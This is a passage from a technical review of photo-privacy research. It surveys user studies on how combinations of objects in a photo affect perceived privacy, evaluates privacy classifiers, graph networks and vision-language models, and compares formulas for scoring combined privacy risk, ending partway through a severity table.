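The survey also asked people to explain their rankings in writing. Two researchers sorted the answers into three themes and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One theme was social norms. Some people felt safer sharing a photo with other people in it. Some thought party photos were fine to post because everyone there knows that someone is taking pictures. Some wanted permission before posting a picture of anyone else, and some didn't mind revealing a little more when similar information was already public.

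A second theme was what viewers might infer or link together. One participant worried that a poster in the background might carry propaganda they didn't agree with, which viewers could wrongly link to them. Another wrote that a full name plus all the other details would amount to "an information breach". A full name by itself had no significant effect on the ratings, so at least this person was thinking about the combination.

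The last theme was harm that is hard to undo. People mentioned stalkers and burglars who might use an address, fraud using a birth date, and the stigma of some health conditions.

Akcay and colleagues fit these themes into a layered model in which people start with a rule of thumb about what is normal to post. If something seems wrong, they think about what others could work out and what might follow. This is a reasonable guess, but participants wrote their explanations after ranking the objects, so the reasons they gave may not match the order in which they thought of them, or even what influenced them at the time.

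### When a second person makes a photo less private

The participant who felt better with company in a photo was not unusual. In *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online* (2020), Hoyle, Stark and colleagues showed 279 American crowdworkers real photos of the insides of homes. Each person saw up to ten photos from a set of 60, which varied in the number of people, the type of room and whether there was a screen. Participants said whether each photo was private and shouldn't be on social media, imagining in turn that they had come across it, had taken it, or were in it. For photos without people, they imagined instead that it was their own home.

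When participants imagined being in the photo or owning the home, the share who called it private was:

- 20.8% with nobody in it
- 32.9% with one man
- 44.5% with one woman
- 18.1% with two women
- 10.0% with a man and a woman

A rule that judges a photo only by its most sensitive object can't produce this pattern. If 44.5% of people consider a photo of a woman alone private, then under that rule at least as many should consider a photo of a woman and a man private. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that more people in a photo may indicate a more social, even public, occasion. If so, people judged the contents together, and the combination made the photo more acceptable to post.

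The photos of couples were different photos, not the same ones with a man added, so the comparison is less clean than one with generated pictures. There were only six photos of each type, and the researchers dropped photos of two men for lack of data. Still, the results held when they removed the highest- and lowest-rated photos of each type.

In the experiment with generated pictures, a second person made participants less comfortable. The most likely reason is that this person was added to the background and might not have agreed to be in the photo, whereas a couple at home may look as if they are posing, or at least spending time together. Neither study tested this explanation. Hoyle and colleagues checked afterwards whether people were looking at the camera, which suggests that they knew about the photo. When people were looking at the camera, the odds of a "private" rating were about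 40% lower if participants imagined having taken the photo or being in it. But people looked at the camera less often in the photos of two people, so this can't explain why those photos seemed less private.

### Screens and bedrooms

The two studies suggest that people care about what is on a screen and hardly at all about the screen itself, which could explain why their findings on screens also seem to disagree. Hoyle and colleagues expected screens to make photos more private, but found that they lowered the odds of a "private" rating by about 30%. All the screens in their photos were blank, while the ones that troubled people in the newer study showed usernames, email addresses and phone numbers. An object detector that reports only "laptop" leaves out what the screen shows.

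The evidence about places is weaker. Hoyle and colleagues found that bedrooms were no more private than kitchens, living rooms or home offices. However, they excluded photos of undressed people or intimate activity and used only photos that had already been posted publicly, which may have removed much of what makes a bedroom private. The office lowered comfort compared with the café, but those pictures had the confounds already described. Scene context probably matters to people in some cases, but neither experiment is strong evidence for this.

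The participant's imagined role mattered more consistently. People were more likely to call a photo private when they imagined being in it than when they imagined seeing or taking it, except with photos of a man and a woman. People who described themselves as private had about three times the odds of calling a photo private. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that detecting what is in an image is unlikely to be enough to manage privacy.

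### What people keep on their phones

In *Towards A Taxonomy of Content Sensitivity and Sharing Preferences for Photos* (2020), Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues asked 116 Americans to look through their phones for a photo they would show nobody, then for ones they would keep from family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances. Participants could upload the photo, find a similar one online or describe it in words. This let the researchers learn about photos that never reach Flickr.

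Participants named 181 things that made their photos sensitive. A separate group of 14 people sorted these into categories, which the researchers then grouped into 28. Medical conditions and treatment were among the things people were unlikely to share, which fits the strong reaction to medicine in the café. Most of the medical examples, including wounds, rashes and a relative's accident, were more graphic than a packet of pills.

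Many of the 181 items aren't objects. For example, parents often post photos of children, and these were sensitive when the child was naked, inappropriately dressed or in danger. A detector therefore needs to find the child and also relate the child to clothing, surroundings or activity.

Other reasons for not sharing a photo can't be seen in it. One woman wouldn't show her supervisor a photo taken with her boyfriend because she had called in sick that day. People were least willing to share other people's information, such as a friend's to-do list or a brother's diploma. Their average willingness was 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, though this comes from only nine examples. The diploma was sensitive because it belonged to someone else, even though a diploma is usually something to be proud of.

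Participants also rated how likely they were to share each photo with 20 kinds of recipient. They were most willing to share with a partner, at 4.33 on average. Close friends, close relatives and members of the household came next, at around 2.6, and participants were even less willing to share with colleagues, supervisors and people they barely knew. Some photos reversed this order, as contextual integrity would predict. People wouldn't show a partner evidence of an affair, and they would rather show a photo of themselves fooling around at work to close friends than to relatives.

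Li and colleagues didn't test combinations, and their question may have discouraged people from mentioning them, because most people asked what content in a photo is sensitive will probably name one thing. Participants still mentioned a relationship between things in their answers about children and other people's belongings.

### People in the background of other people's photos

Someone who appears in another person's photo usually has no say in whether it goes online. Niu, Meng-Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied how such bystanders feel in *I am not the primary focus*, in which 486 people each rated their comfort in 16 scenarios.

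Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *A Multimodal AI Approach for Predicting Personal Privacy Preferences in Photo Sharing*. They found that comfort depended on facial expression, how sensitive the content was and how prominent the person was in the photo. All of these concern how a face appears, which a yes-or-no face flag does not record. People's ratings of the same scenario also differed a great deal, and were often inconsistent with their stated attitudes to privacy.

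The researchers then tested how well Qwen-2.5-VL 32B, a vision-language model from 2025, could predict whether a given person would be comfortable. With only the photo and a description of the scenario, it was right 65.7% of the time. The published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would have done better, at about 74%. With a description of the relevant factors, the model reached 78.1%, and a version that also learned from each person's statements and earlier choices reached 84.5%.

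That best version works out conditions under which the person tends to be uncomfortable, and it predicts discomfort if any one of them applies, whatever else is in the scenario. This rule is a form of the dominance effect, applied to circumstances as well as objects. The version's accuracy doesn't show that the rule is right, because the researchers didn't compare it with one that weighs the conditions together.

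People in the café experiment also disagreed about which objects matter, which is a problem for any fixed ranking. When asked which background object mattered least beside their face, 18 of the 51 people in the café group chose the landmark, 13 the other person, 11 the tattoo, 9 the poster and none the medicine. So even if each person judges a photo by its worst object, software would have to learn which object that is for each of them, except in the few cases, such as medicine, where nearly everyone agrees.

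## Do classifiers predict privacy better when they use objects and scenes?

A classifier learns from labels, so nobody has to specify whether people judge the objects in a photo one by one or together. If combinations affect the labels, a classifier that receives both the objects and the scene should predict privacy labels better than one that receives either alone. A classifier that also relates the objects to each other should do better still. Researchers have built all these kinds of classifiers, but their results give little evidence that relations between objects help.

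### From edges to objects

Early programs couldn't recognise most objects. *Toward Automated Online Photo Privacy* (Squicciarini, Caragea and Balakavi, 2017) used hand-designed features, such as colours, edge directions and faces. The best visual feature was SIFT, which finds distinctive points in an image and describes each in a way that stays the same if the object moves, turns or changes size. The program sorts these descriptions into a vocabulary of "visual words" and counts how often each word occurs. It can learn that some words are common in private photos, but it can't identify what they show.

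SIFT and user tags together gave 90% accuracy. Without tags, the best result was about 80%, from SIFT and a measure of the emotions a photo evokes. Tags are words people type in, such as "birthday", so they can add information that isn't in the picture.

Later programs used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn visual features from examples. *Image Privacy Prediction Using Deep Neural Networks* (Tonge and Caragea, 2019) fed the output of four CNNs already trained to recognise everyday objects into a privacy classifier. Features from a CNN called ResNet predicted privacy best, and did so better than SIFT. The CNNs also supplied "deep tags", the names of the most probable objects, for photos with few or no tags. Visual features predicted privacy better than tags, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

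### Choosing which cue to trust

*Dynamic Deep Multi-modal Fusion for Image Privacy Prediction* (Tonge and Caragea, 2019) trained separate classifiers on the objects, scenes and tags of photos from PicAlert. The object classifier found 49% of the private photos, the scene classifier 51% and the tag classifier 57%.

Each of these figures is the classifier's recall on the private class, the share of truly private photos that it calls private:

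private recall = private photos called private / all private photos

Recall on the public class is the share of public photos that a classifier labels public, and balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls on the public and private classes. Ordinary accuracy can mislead because most photos in these datasets are public. If three quarters are public, a classifier that labels every photo public is 75% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

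For 73% of the private photos, at least one of the three classifiers was correct, so a program that always picked the right classifier would find 16 percentage points more of them than the tag classifier alone. Simple ways of combining the classifiers found far fewer, 53% with a majority vote and 55% with a single classifier trained on all the features. In one example, the scene classifier gave a private bedroom photo a 62% chance of being private, but the classifier trained on all the features gave it only 21%.

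Tonge and Caragea's own method, DMFP, chooses which of three classifiers to use for each photo. When the three disagree, it finds labelled photos that resemble the new one, either in content or in the probabilities the classifiers gave them. It uses these to estimate whether each classifier is likely to be right about the new photo, then takes a weighted vote among the classifiers it judges likely to be right. DMFP found 62.7% of the private photos. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the published recalls, was about 78%, compared with 74% for tags alone.

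Using objects, scenes and tags together helps, but DMFP mostly chooses among the predictions of three separate classifiers. One classifier uses the bedroom and another uses the person, but neither is trained to predict privacy from the two together. The gain shows that different features reveal different private photos, but not that combinations of features make photos private.

### How a graph network reaches a decision

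Graph networks were meant to relate the objects directly. Yang and colleagues published GIP (Graph-based Image Privacy) in 2020, and Stoidis and Cavallaro (2022), in *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor*, simplified it into GPA (Graph Privacy Advisor). A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. GIP and GPA have a node for each category of object that their detector knows, such as the 80 COCO categories, and two privacy nodes, "public" and "private". They process a photo in five steps:

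1. An object detector finds the objects in the photo.
2. Each node gets its starting numbers. In GPA, an object node gets a count, so two people at a table put a 2 on "person" and a 1 on "dining table". A small layer turns the scene classifier's 365 scores into two numbers, one for each privacy node. GIP instead gives each object node 4,096 numbers that a CNN extracts from that part of the photo, and a second CNN supplies the privacy nodes with numbers for the whole image.
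3. The nodes pass their numbers along the links. In each of three rounds, a node combines what it receives with what it already has, and learned "gates" control how much of the old information it keeps.
4. An attention step gives each object a weight between 0 and 1 for each privacy node, so that a bed, say, can count for more than a clock.
5. A small classifier gives each privacy node a score, and the higher score decides the label.

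The links are the same for every photo, because they come from the training set. GIP links objects only to the privacy nodes, and the strength of each link is

A(v, y) = M(v, y) / M(y)

where M(y) is the number of training photos with label y, and M(v, y) is the number of those that contain object v. If 600 of 1,000 private photos contain a person, the link between "person" and "private" has a strength of 0.6. GPA was designed to link two objects if they appear together in at least one training photo. Stoidis and Cavallaro hoped that this would uncover revealing patterns and stop very common objects, especially people, from dominating the result.

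Their experiments on PrivacyAlert seemed to support this. GPA was 83.28% accurate with these links and 81.48% accurate when every node was linked to every other. Links based on how often each object appears in private and public photos gave nearly the same accuracy, 83.16%. Private recall was also higher with scenes and object counts together (51%) than with scenes alone (43%) or counts alone (31%).

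### Taking the graph models apart

Both teams trained their models end to end, adjusting the graph and at least part of the image-processing network together to reduce the same errors. If such a model does well, its score alone doesn't show which part is responsible. GIP, for instance, beat a single CNN by about 3 points of balanced accuracy, but it also contained a second CNN and had over 500 million adjustable parameters.

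Xompero and Cavallaro separated the parts by fixing some while training the rest, and by removing others. They also built a much simpler model for comparison, called S2P ("scene to privacy"). It adds one layer to an unchanged, ready-made scene classifier, which turns the 365 scene scores into a private score and a public score. Each score needs 365 weights and one constant, so training adjusts only 2 × 366 = 732 parameters.

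They tested the models on PrivacyAlert and on the Image Privacy Dataset (IPD), which combines PicAlert with private photos from VISPR. The table gives balanced accuracy, with private recall in brackets, both as percentages.

| Model | What it receives | IPD | PrivacyAlert |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | Scene scores | 80.45 (72.44) | 75.39 (63.11) |
| GPA, revised | Scene scores and object counts | 81.08 (74.18) | 75.43 (63.11) |
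| Plain network | Object counts | 74.65 (75.09) | 73.78 (70.67) |
| GIP, without whole-image features | CNN features of each object | 63.42 (63.06) | 70.88 (75.78) |

GPA trains about 14,100 parameters and scores 0.63 points higher than S2P on IPD and 0.04 points higher on PrivacyAlert. The PrivacyAlert test set has only 450 private photos, so balanced accuracy on it has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 0.04-point difference is therefore meaningless, and even the 1.6-point difference between scenes and object counts could be due to chance. IPD's larger test set lowers the standard error to about 0.5 points, so the lead of nearly 6 points for scenes over object counts is real on that dataset.

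When Xompero and Cavallaro replaced GPA's scene information with zeros or random numbers, the model gave every photo the same label. GIP did almost the same when they kept both of its CNNs fixed. Object counts do contain some useful information, since a plain network with no graph reached about 74% with them, but the graph couldn't use it without a trained image network feeding the privacy nodes.

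Xompero and Cavallaro also found a mistake in GPA's code. The design called for links between objects that appear together, but the code did not create them. They corrected the mistake and retrained the model, training the scene layer beforehand and then keeping it unchanged. The corrected version labelled every PrivacyAlert photo public and every IPD photo private, as the uncorrected version had under the same training. They blame the corrected version's failure on the lack of links between the objects and the privacy nodes. They got GPA's scores in the table only after giving it the links from GIP, which don't connect objects to each other.

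GPA's best result is therefore not evidence that linking pairs of objects helps. The earlier comparison, where GPA seemed to gain nearly 2 points from such links, isn't evidence either if Stoidis and Cavallaro ran it with the same code.

GIP may be better than the table suggests. The table shows the version that worked best for Xompero and Cavallaro on PrivacyAlert. When they trained the full model on IPD, it soon labelled nearly every photo private, and they couldn't reproduce the 77% balanced accuracy that Yang and colleagues had reported. The original split of the photos into training and test sets wasn't available. Xompero and Cavallaro trained most models only once, so small differences between them could also be due to luck in training.

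### Do objects add anything to scenes?

Another of their comparisons tests this more directly, without a graph. They gave a standard classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), the names of the ten most probable scenes in each photo. Adding the names of the ten most probable objects raised balanced accuracy from 78.8% to 81.6% on IPD and from 72.1% to 76.3% on PrivacyAlert.

But an SVM given the scene network's full numerical output, and no objects, did better than both, with 83.1% and 78.5%. A scene network probably recognises a bathroom partly by the bath, so its output already includes much information about objects. A separate list of objects then helps mainly when the scene information is crude.

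The SVM beats S2P on PrivacyAlert because it labels more photos private. It found 80% of the private photos, while S2P found 63%. But only 54% of the SVM's warnings were correct, compared with 63% of S2P's. Which classifier is better depends on how many false warnings people will put up with.

The best score that Xompero and Cavallaro list for PrivacyAlert is 82.7%, from GMMF, a fusion model that learns how much weight to give each photo's objects, scenes and user tags. GMMF was tested before some of the photos disappeared from Flickr, so its score isn't exactly comparable with the others. It also needs user tags to reach this score, and photos straight from a phone don't have them.

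Results on IPD may overstate how useful scenes are. Yang and colleagues took nearly half of IPD's private photos from VISPR and all of its public ones from PicAlert. The two collections had different rules for choosing photos. VISPR, for example, left out poor-quality and historic ones. A classifier could therefore score higher by learning which collection a photo came from, and a network that processes the whole image is well suited to learning this. PrivacyAlert doesn't have this problem, and scenes have no clear advantage there.

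S2P's mistakes show that scene information alone isn't enough to predict privacy. It labelled a photo of a family with children around a kitchen table as public, and one of a toy toilet as private, apparently because it had learned to treat bathrooms as private. It also missed private photos of a person on a beach or in a gym, since most photos of such places are public. To get these right, a program would have to consider the person and the place together. GPA receives information about both but does no better on PrivacyAlert.

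### Most of the test photos can't show a combination

Xompero and Cavallaro counted the types of object their detector found in each photo. It found one type or none in about 70% of PrivacyAlert photos and 80% of IPD photos. Five people count as one type, so a photo of a crowd gives these models no combination of objects to use.

If relating objects to each other raised accuracy by 5 points on photos with at least two types of object, accuracy over the whole dataset would rise by only 1.5 points on PrivacyAlert and 1 point on IPD. On PrivacyAlert, the gain is about the size of the sampling error, so a useful method could easily show no clear improvement.

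The photos may contain more objects than the detector found, because it recognized only the 80 COCO categories and discarded detections below 60% confidence. The medicine packet in the café photo, for example, would not appear in the graph.

The failure of these graph models is therefore weak evidence against compositional risk, though it does show that their scores don't support it. A proper test would need photos that each contain several sensitive objects, a detector that recognises those objects, and labels that could change when one object is removed.

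### Counting people

In 2024, Xompero, Bontonou and colleagues, in *Explaining models relating objects and privacy*, looked at what models learn from object lists. They used a method called integrated gradients, which starts from an imaginary photo with no objects. It raises the count and the detector's confidence for each object from zero to their real values, and adds up how much each one changes the model's output along the way. The contributions φ add up to the whole difference between the real photo and the empty one:

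f(photo) − f(empty) = sum of all φ

For the private photos that the models classified correctly, the person category mattered far more than any other, followed by chairs, ties, beds and dining tables. One of the two models was also more likely to predict "public" when its input included three or more people.

Xompero and colleagues then replaced the models with rules that anyone could apply by hand. Labeling a photo private if it contains at least one person gave a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on PrivacyAlert, and labeling it private only if it contains one or two people gave 74.1%. The two trained models scored 71.6% and 74.3%, so training gave almost no improvement over counting people.

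A rule that labels photos private only when they contain people misses private photos of documents, cars and online conversations, and wrongly flags photos of strangers walking past a landmark. Only about 40% of the photos that contained a person were private. The rule also treats a couple like a person alone, although participants in Hoyle and colleagues' study considered photos of a man and a woman much less private than photos of one person.

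The reliance on people is partly forced on these models, because COCO has no category for passports or letters.

The rules did far worse on IPD, where Xompero and Cavallaro report a balanced accuracy of 35% for the rule of one or two people. This is well below guessing, and reversing the rule would give 65%. Their figures imply that 73% of the public photos contain a person but only 30% of the private ones. This is hard to reconcile with Stoidis and Cavallaro's statement that 63% of PicAlert's private photos show people, so the result may be an error.

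### Judging each object from its surroundings

All of these models label the whole photo. *Beyond Visual Appearances* (Jiang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) instead labels each object in the photo as sensitive or not. For example, a man in a suit speaking at a lectern has chosen to appear in public, so the paper treats his face as not sensitive. It treats the face of a casually dressed passer-by in the street as sensitive, though the two faces may look much alike.

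Their system, PrivacyGuard, turns the photo into a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them, such as a man standing behind a lectern. Unlike the links in GIP and GPA, these relations come from the photo itself. Few objects in a typical photo are sensitive, so during training the system adds slightly altered copies of the sensitive ones. It then adds direct links between related objects, passes information along all the links, and gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be sensitive.

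Jiang and colleagues trained PrivacyGuard on PRIVACY1000, a set of 1,000 Flickr photos in which an object counted as sensitive if more than half of the annotators said so. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the system's "sensitive" labels that are correct). On the photos held back for validation, PrivacyGuard scored 0.94, and YOLOv5, an ordinary object detector trained for the same task, scored 0.75.

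They then tested both systems on MOSAIC, a set of 13,384 images from television programmes in which the broadcaster had pixelated faces, number plates and other details. They filled the pixelated areas with generated content and checked whether the systems picked out the same areas. PrivacyGuard again scored 0.94, while YOLOv5 fell to 0.39.

These scores are much better than any in whole-photo classification, but they don't show how much the surroundings contribute. YOLOv5 differs from PrivacyGuard in many ways besides ignoring relations. Simpler graph networks using the same scene graphs scored 0.89 and 0.91, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version that classifies each object by itself. PrivacyGuard also did as well on television footage as on photos like those it was trained on, which is unusual. The validation set had only about 200 photos, and PRIVACY1000 isn't public, so other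 researchers can't easily check the result.

Jiang and colleagues present another test as proof that PrivacyGuard uses context, but it is weak evidence. When they covered two or three small squares in each photo, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.90, which they describe as a dramatic drop caused by hiding key objects. Rotating or resizing the photos, which hides little or nothing, lowered F1 almost as much, to 0.91.

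*SHAN* (2024) similarly combines a scene graph with a sensitivity label for each object. In its example, a woman dancing in the street is the subject of the photo and is labeled not sensitive, while the pedestrians and road signs around her are labeled sensitive. That default is reasonable for a street performer, but it would be wrong if the photographer had filmed her without her knowledge. A scene graph can describe where people are and what they are doing, but not whether they agreed to the photo.

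### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM could in principle do all of this at once. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (October 2025), Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro tested the open models LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no training for this task. The researchers asked them whether each image was likely to contain private information.

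S2P had a higher balanced accuracy than LLaVA on both PrivacyAlert (75.4% vs. 73.4%) and IPD (80.5% vs. 71.3%). LLaVA found 89% of the private photos in PrivacyAlert, but only because it labeled more than half of all photos private, and 41% of those labels were correct. This is about as good as predicting privacy by counting the people in a photo.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to LLaVA's results. With a prompt based on the instructions that PrivacyAlert's labellers had received, its accuracy on PrivacyAlert rose from 65.4% to 81.5%, the same as S2P's, though its balanced accuracy fell slightly. But on IPD, LLaVA found only 10% of the private photos with this prompt.

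MiniCPM gave no clear answer to the simple question for about 90% of the photos, often writing several sentences without the requested yes or no. With the labellers' instructions, it gave unclear answers about a fifth of the time. The researchers calculated the results twice, counting unclear answers first as "private" and then as "public", which gives the range of possible results.

The VLMs were also much slower than S2P. LLaVA took about half a second per photo on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, while S2P took less than a hundredth of a second on an old consumer graphics card. The other two VLMs took about 2 and 5 seconds on a card less powerful than the H100 but more powerful than the one S2P used. Half a second is fast enough for someone posting one photo, but S2P could check thousands of photos on a cheap computer without sending them anywhere.

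LLaVA was the most robust to damaged images. Baia and colleagues compressed, darkened and brightened the PrivacyAlert photos and added noise to them. LLaVA's answers changed little, and most of the changes were from "public" to "private", which is the safer direction. This is less impressive because LLaVA already labels most photos private. Phi-3.5-Vision gave unclear answers more often, with their share rising from 7% to 33% under the heaviest noise. S2P handled compression well but got worse with heavy noise and in very dark images.

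Baia and colleagues conclude that large VLMs don't yet outperform models built for privacy. This is true of the three VLMs they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Much stronger VLMs exist now, and we can't infer from the study how well they would do.

Better models may not score much higher on these datasets. PrivacyAlert's labels record how comfortable labellers were with sharing a photo, so a VLM that detects a readable address and classifies the photo as private is marked wrong if the labellers were happy to post it. Disagreement among labellers also limits any model's score.

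### Naming the kind of information

The newest approach, *PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), predicts which kinds of personal information a photo contains instead of simply labeling it private or public. It makes these predictions through a list of visual concepts that a person can read. Pei, Sun and colleagues point out that many different objects can reveal the same kind of information, and that objects of the same type can reveal different kinds.

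They first asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to suggest concepts for each kind of information. A concept is useful if its wording is close in meaning to its own category and far from all the others, so they scored each one by

q = a − η

where a is its similarity to its own category and η is its similarity to the closest other category. They kept the concepts with the highest scores and removed near-duplicates. The program compares a photo with every remaining concept, once for the image as a whole and once for each region in a grid. It then turns the matches into a score for each kind of information, with learned weights for how much the whole image and the regions should count.

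Pei and colleagues report that their method beat the competing methods on all four measures, on both VISPR and a second dataset called FineViP. Because the program analyzes both the whole image and its parts, it can use the setting as well as small details. A user could also see which concepts led to a warning, which a "private" label alone wouldn't show.

However, the program treats concepts as separate evidence for each kind of information, so its output, like VISPR's flags, doesn't connect a medicine packet to a face. It also follows the any-flag rule, so a photo counts as safe only if no category is detected.

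## Can the risk of a combination be scored?

A risk score can rank two photos that would get the same binary label. But the score's designer has to decide how to combine the risks from different objects, and some scores are little more than a numerical version of the any-flag rule, which marks a photo as private if any object in it is flagged.

Let xᵢ be 1 if object i is in the photo and 0 if it isn't, and let wᵢ be the risk that object i carries by itself. There are three common ways to combine them:

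- The maximum rule is S = max(w₁x₁, …, wₙxₙ), so the riskiest object sets the score.
- A weighted sum is S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, so every object adds its own weight, whatever else is in the photo.
- A sum with extra terms is S = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where the weight wᵢⱼ counts only if objects i and j are both in the photo.

Suppose the medicine packet in the café photo has a weight of 3, the face 2 and the café's name 1, with an extra 4 when medicine and a face appear together. Taking the highest weight gives a score of 3, adding the weights gives 6, and including the extra term gives 10. Cropping out the face lowers these scores by 0, 2 and 6. Only the rule with extra terms accounts for the face mattering more because the medicine is there.

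### Letting the worst object decide

Orekondy and colleagues scored VISPR photos with the maximum rule:

risk = max over all attributes a of (yₐ × uₐ)

Here yₐ is how likely the image is to show attribute a, and uₐ is the user's rating of that attribute, from 1 (privacy not violated) to 5 (extremely violated). The researchers collected ratings by asking 305 crowdworkers to imagine they had accidentally posted each of the 67 kinds of personal information on a site where only a slow moderator could delete it. The answers varied so much that the researchers sorted people into 30 profiles. The same photo can therefore score 2 for one person and 5 for another.

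They trained one program to detect the attributes and apply the formula, and another to predict the score directly from the image. The programs were off by an average of 0.66 and 0.64 points, respectively. But the correct scores came from applying the same formula to the attributes that annotators had ticked, so this accuracy doesn't show that taking the maximum is the right way to combine objects. In another test, the attribute-detecting program matched people's stated preferences better than their own reactions to photos did on precision and recall, though its average error was slightly worse. Most of those photos showed only one attribute, so they couldn't test combinations either.

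Multiplying by yₐ also mixes up how likely it is that something is in the image with how bad its disclosure would be. If the program assigns a 60% probability to a passport being in the image, and the user rates passports 5, the result is 3. Something she rates 3 gets the same score if the program assigns it a probability of 100%.

Still, the maximum has an advantage when the weights are ratings, because it needs only their order. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, explains that numbers on an ordinal scale can be compared but not meaningfully added. He gives the example of a five-grade air-quality scale whose grades could just as well be numbered 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. If privacy ratings run from 1 to 5, three objects rated 2 add up to 6, more than one object rated 5. With Marichal's numbering, the same three objects add up to 21, less than the single object's 23.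 The maximum rates the photo with the single object as riskier under both numberings. Adding ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal.

### Adding weights

*Unveiling Real-Life Effects of Online Photo Sharing* (Nguyen, Popescu and Deshayes-Chossart, 2020) uses a weighted sum to estimate how a person's photos would look to a bank, a landlord or an employer. Participants rated objects from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive) for each situation, and 269 objects ended up with a nonzero rating in at least one. The program multiplies each rating by the detector's confidence, adds the results over all of a user's photos, and divides by the number of photos in which the detector found anything.

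Most objects had ratings near zero, and Nguyen and colleagues worried that a crowd of them would drown out a single serious one. They therefore boosted extreme ratings:

boosted rating = r / (1 − |r|/K)^γ

where r is the original rating, and K and γ control the strength of the boost. With K = 4 and γ = 2, for example, a rating of −3 becomes −48, while −0.5 becomes only about −0.65. The higher γ is, the more the sum behaves like a maximum.

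They compared the program's ranking of user profiles with a ranking by people who had looked at all the photos. In the plain weighted sum, the boost helped only for bank loans, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with the better detector. In a version that also learned from rated profiles, the boost helped in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same 100 profiles on which they report results, so these figures are probably a little high.

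A weighted sum rises as objects accumulate, but the medicine adds the same amount whether or not a face is beside it. Marichal points out that weighted averages can't represent this kind of interaction.

Some scores appear to add extra risk for combinations but don't. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) proposes an index for personal data that a language model might leak, which is meant to rise when several items leak together. It rates each item on seven factors, such as how easily the item identifies someone, and adds a term that grows with the number of items. With the paper's settings, this term is 0.175 per item, which is the same as adding 0.175 to each item's own weight, so the total is still a weighted sum. The index then squeezes this total into the range from 0 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens as it rises. As a result, two items together score less than the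 sum of their separate scores, and the index is close to 1 after five items, whatever they are.

For identification, though, adding the scores of separate cues can be exactly right, because the bits of information from independent cues add up. Only related cues need an extra term. For the hospital scrubs and lanyard, that term would be negative because the information they give overlaps.

### Adding terms for particular combinations

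Wagner and Boiten (2017), in *Privacy Risk Assessment*, give an example of a risk that adding up the sensitivity of each fact would miss. It may not be very sensitive that a celebrity was at a nightclub, or that another person was, but the fact that both were there at the same time may be evidence that they met.

Marichal describes a general method for such cases, which gives a weight to every possible subset of items as well as to each item. But 22 attributes have 2²² subsets, or more than four million. *RiskRank* (2016), which deals with risk in interconnected systems, discusses the usual shortcut of allowing interactions only between pairs. That leaves 22 single weights and 231 pair weights for 22 attributes, but VISPR's 67 attributes would need 2,211 pair weights.

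Somebody has to find values for all these weights. The café and office experiment tested 30 pairs of background objects, but one pair had only three raters. A program could instead learn the weights from labelled photos, roughly as Stoidis and Cavallaro hoped GPA would, but most photos in the usual datasets contain too few detected objects for this.

Marichal's subset weights also can't fall when an item is added to the set. This constraint seems sensible for inference risk, since an observer doesn't lose information by seeing another detail. But it doesn't fit people's comfort with sharing, because participants in one study considered photos of a man and a woman less private than photos of a woman alone.

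A cheaper way to build in an interaction is to multiply. Wagner and Boiten note that risk is commonly calculated from likelihood and impact, so one could write:

risk = P(observer works out who it is) × harm if the fact is tied to that person

Suppose the harm from revealing the medicine is 10, and a colleague would recognise the woman with a probability of 0.9 from her face and 0.1 from her clothes and posture. The risk is then 9 with the face and 1 without it. This takes two numbers instead of four million, but they aren't easy to get.

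### Estimating how many people fit

One of those numbers, how identifiable someone is, can be estimated from the size of the group that matches all the details. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) built a program called BRANCH that does this for written posts. A language model picks out the personal details, puts them in an order that makes statistics easy to find, and decides which details depend on which. It then separately estimates the share of people who match each detail, given the details it depends on. The program multiplies these shares by the population to get k, the number of people who match them all.

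The dependence step matters when, for example, a woman mentions that she is on the autism spectrum and has social anxiety, because social anxiety is much more common among autistic people. BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the researchers' own figures about 73% of the time. Zheng and colleagues stress that k = 1 means someone who already knows the writer and the events could name the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

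Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, turned k into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest:

score = log₂ k / log₂ 400,000,000

A group of 1,000 people scores 0.35 and a group of 100,000 scores 0.58. Without the logarithms, both would be practically zero. But a language model generates the shares from what it learned in training, and the team did not check them against real population data. If the model can't estimate anything from a text, the program may default to the whole population of 400 million, so a text whose risk is unknown can be scored as safe.

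Both programs work on text, so a version for photos would also have to read the visual cues correctly. The value of k alone doesn't measure how harmful the disclosed fact would be.

### Four levels of severity

In March 2026, Efthymios Tsaprazlis and colleagues published a score for the privacy risk of combinations in images, as part of the Compositional Privacy Risk Taxonomy (CPRT) in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*. The group's earlier taxonomy, in *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025), deliberately left out combinations to keep the evaluation simple.

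CPRT sorts attributes into four levels by asking four questions in order. The first "yes" decides the level.

| Level | Question | Attributes in the dataset | Weight | Score band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it permanently tied to one person and enough to identify them? | Face or other biometrics, government ID, unique body marking | 330 | 0.711 to 1 |
| 2 | Is it assigned to a person, or does it reveal something sensitive? | Contact details, full legal name, other identifiers (such as a first name or number plate), medical data, financial data, beliefs, nudity, disability, emotional or mental state, race or ethnicity | 30 | 0.514 to 0.711 |
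| 3 | Could it help to identify or profile someone when combined with other details? | Age, gender, location, activities, lifestyle | 5 | 0.292 to 0.514 |
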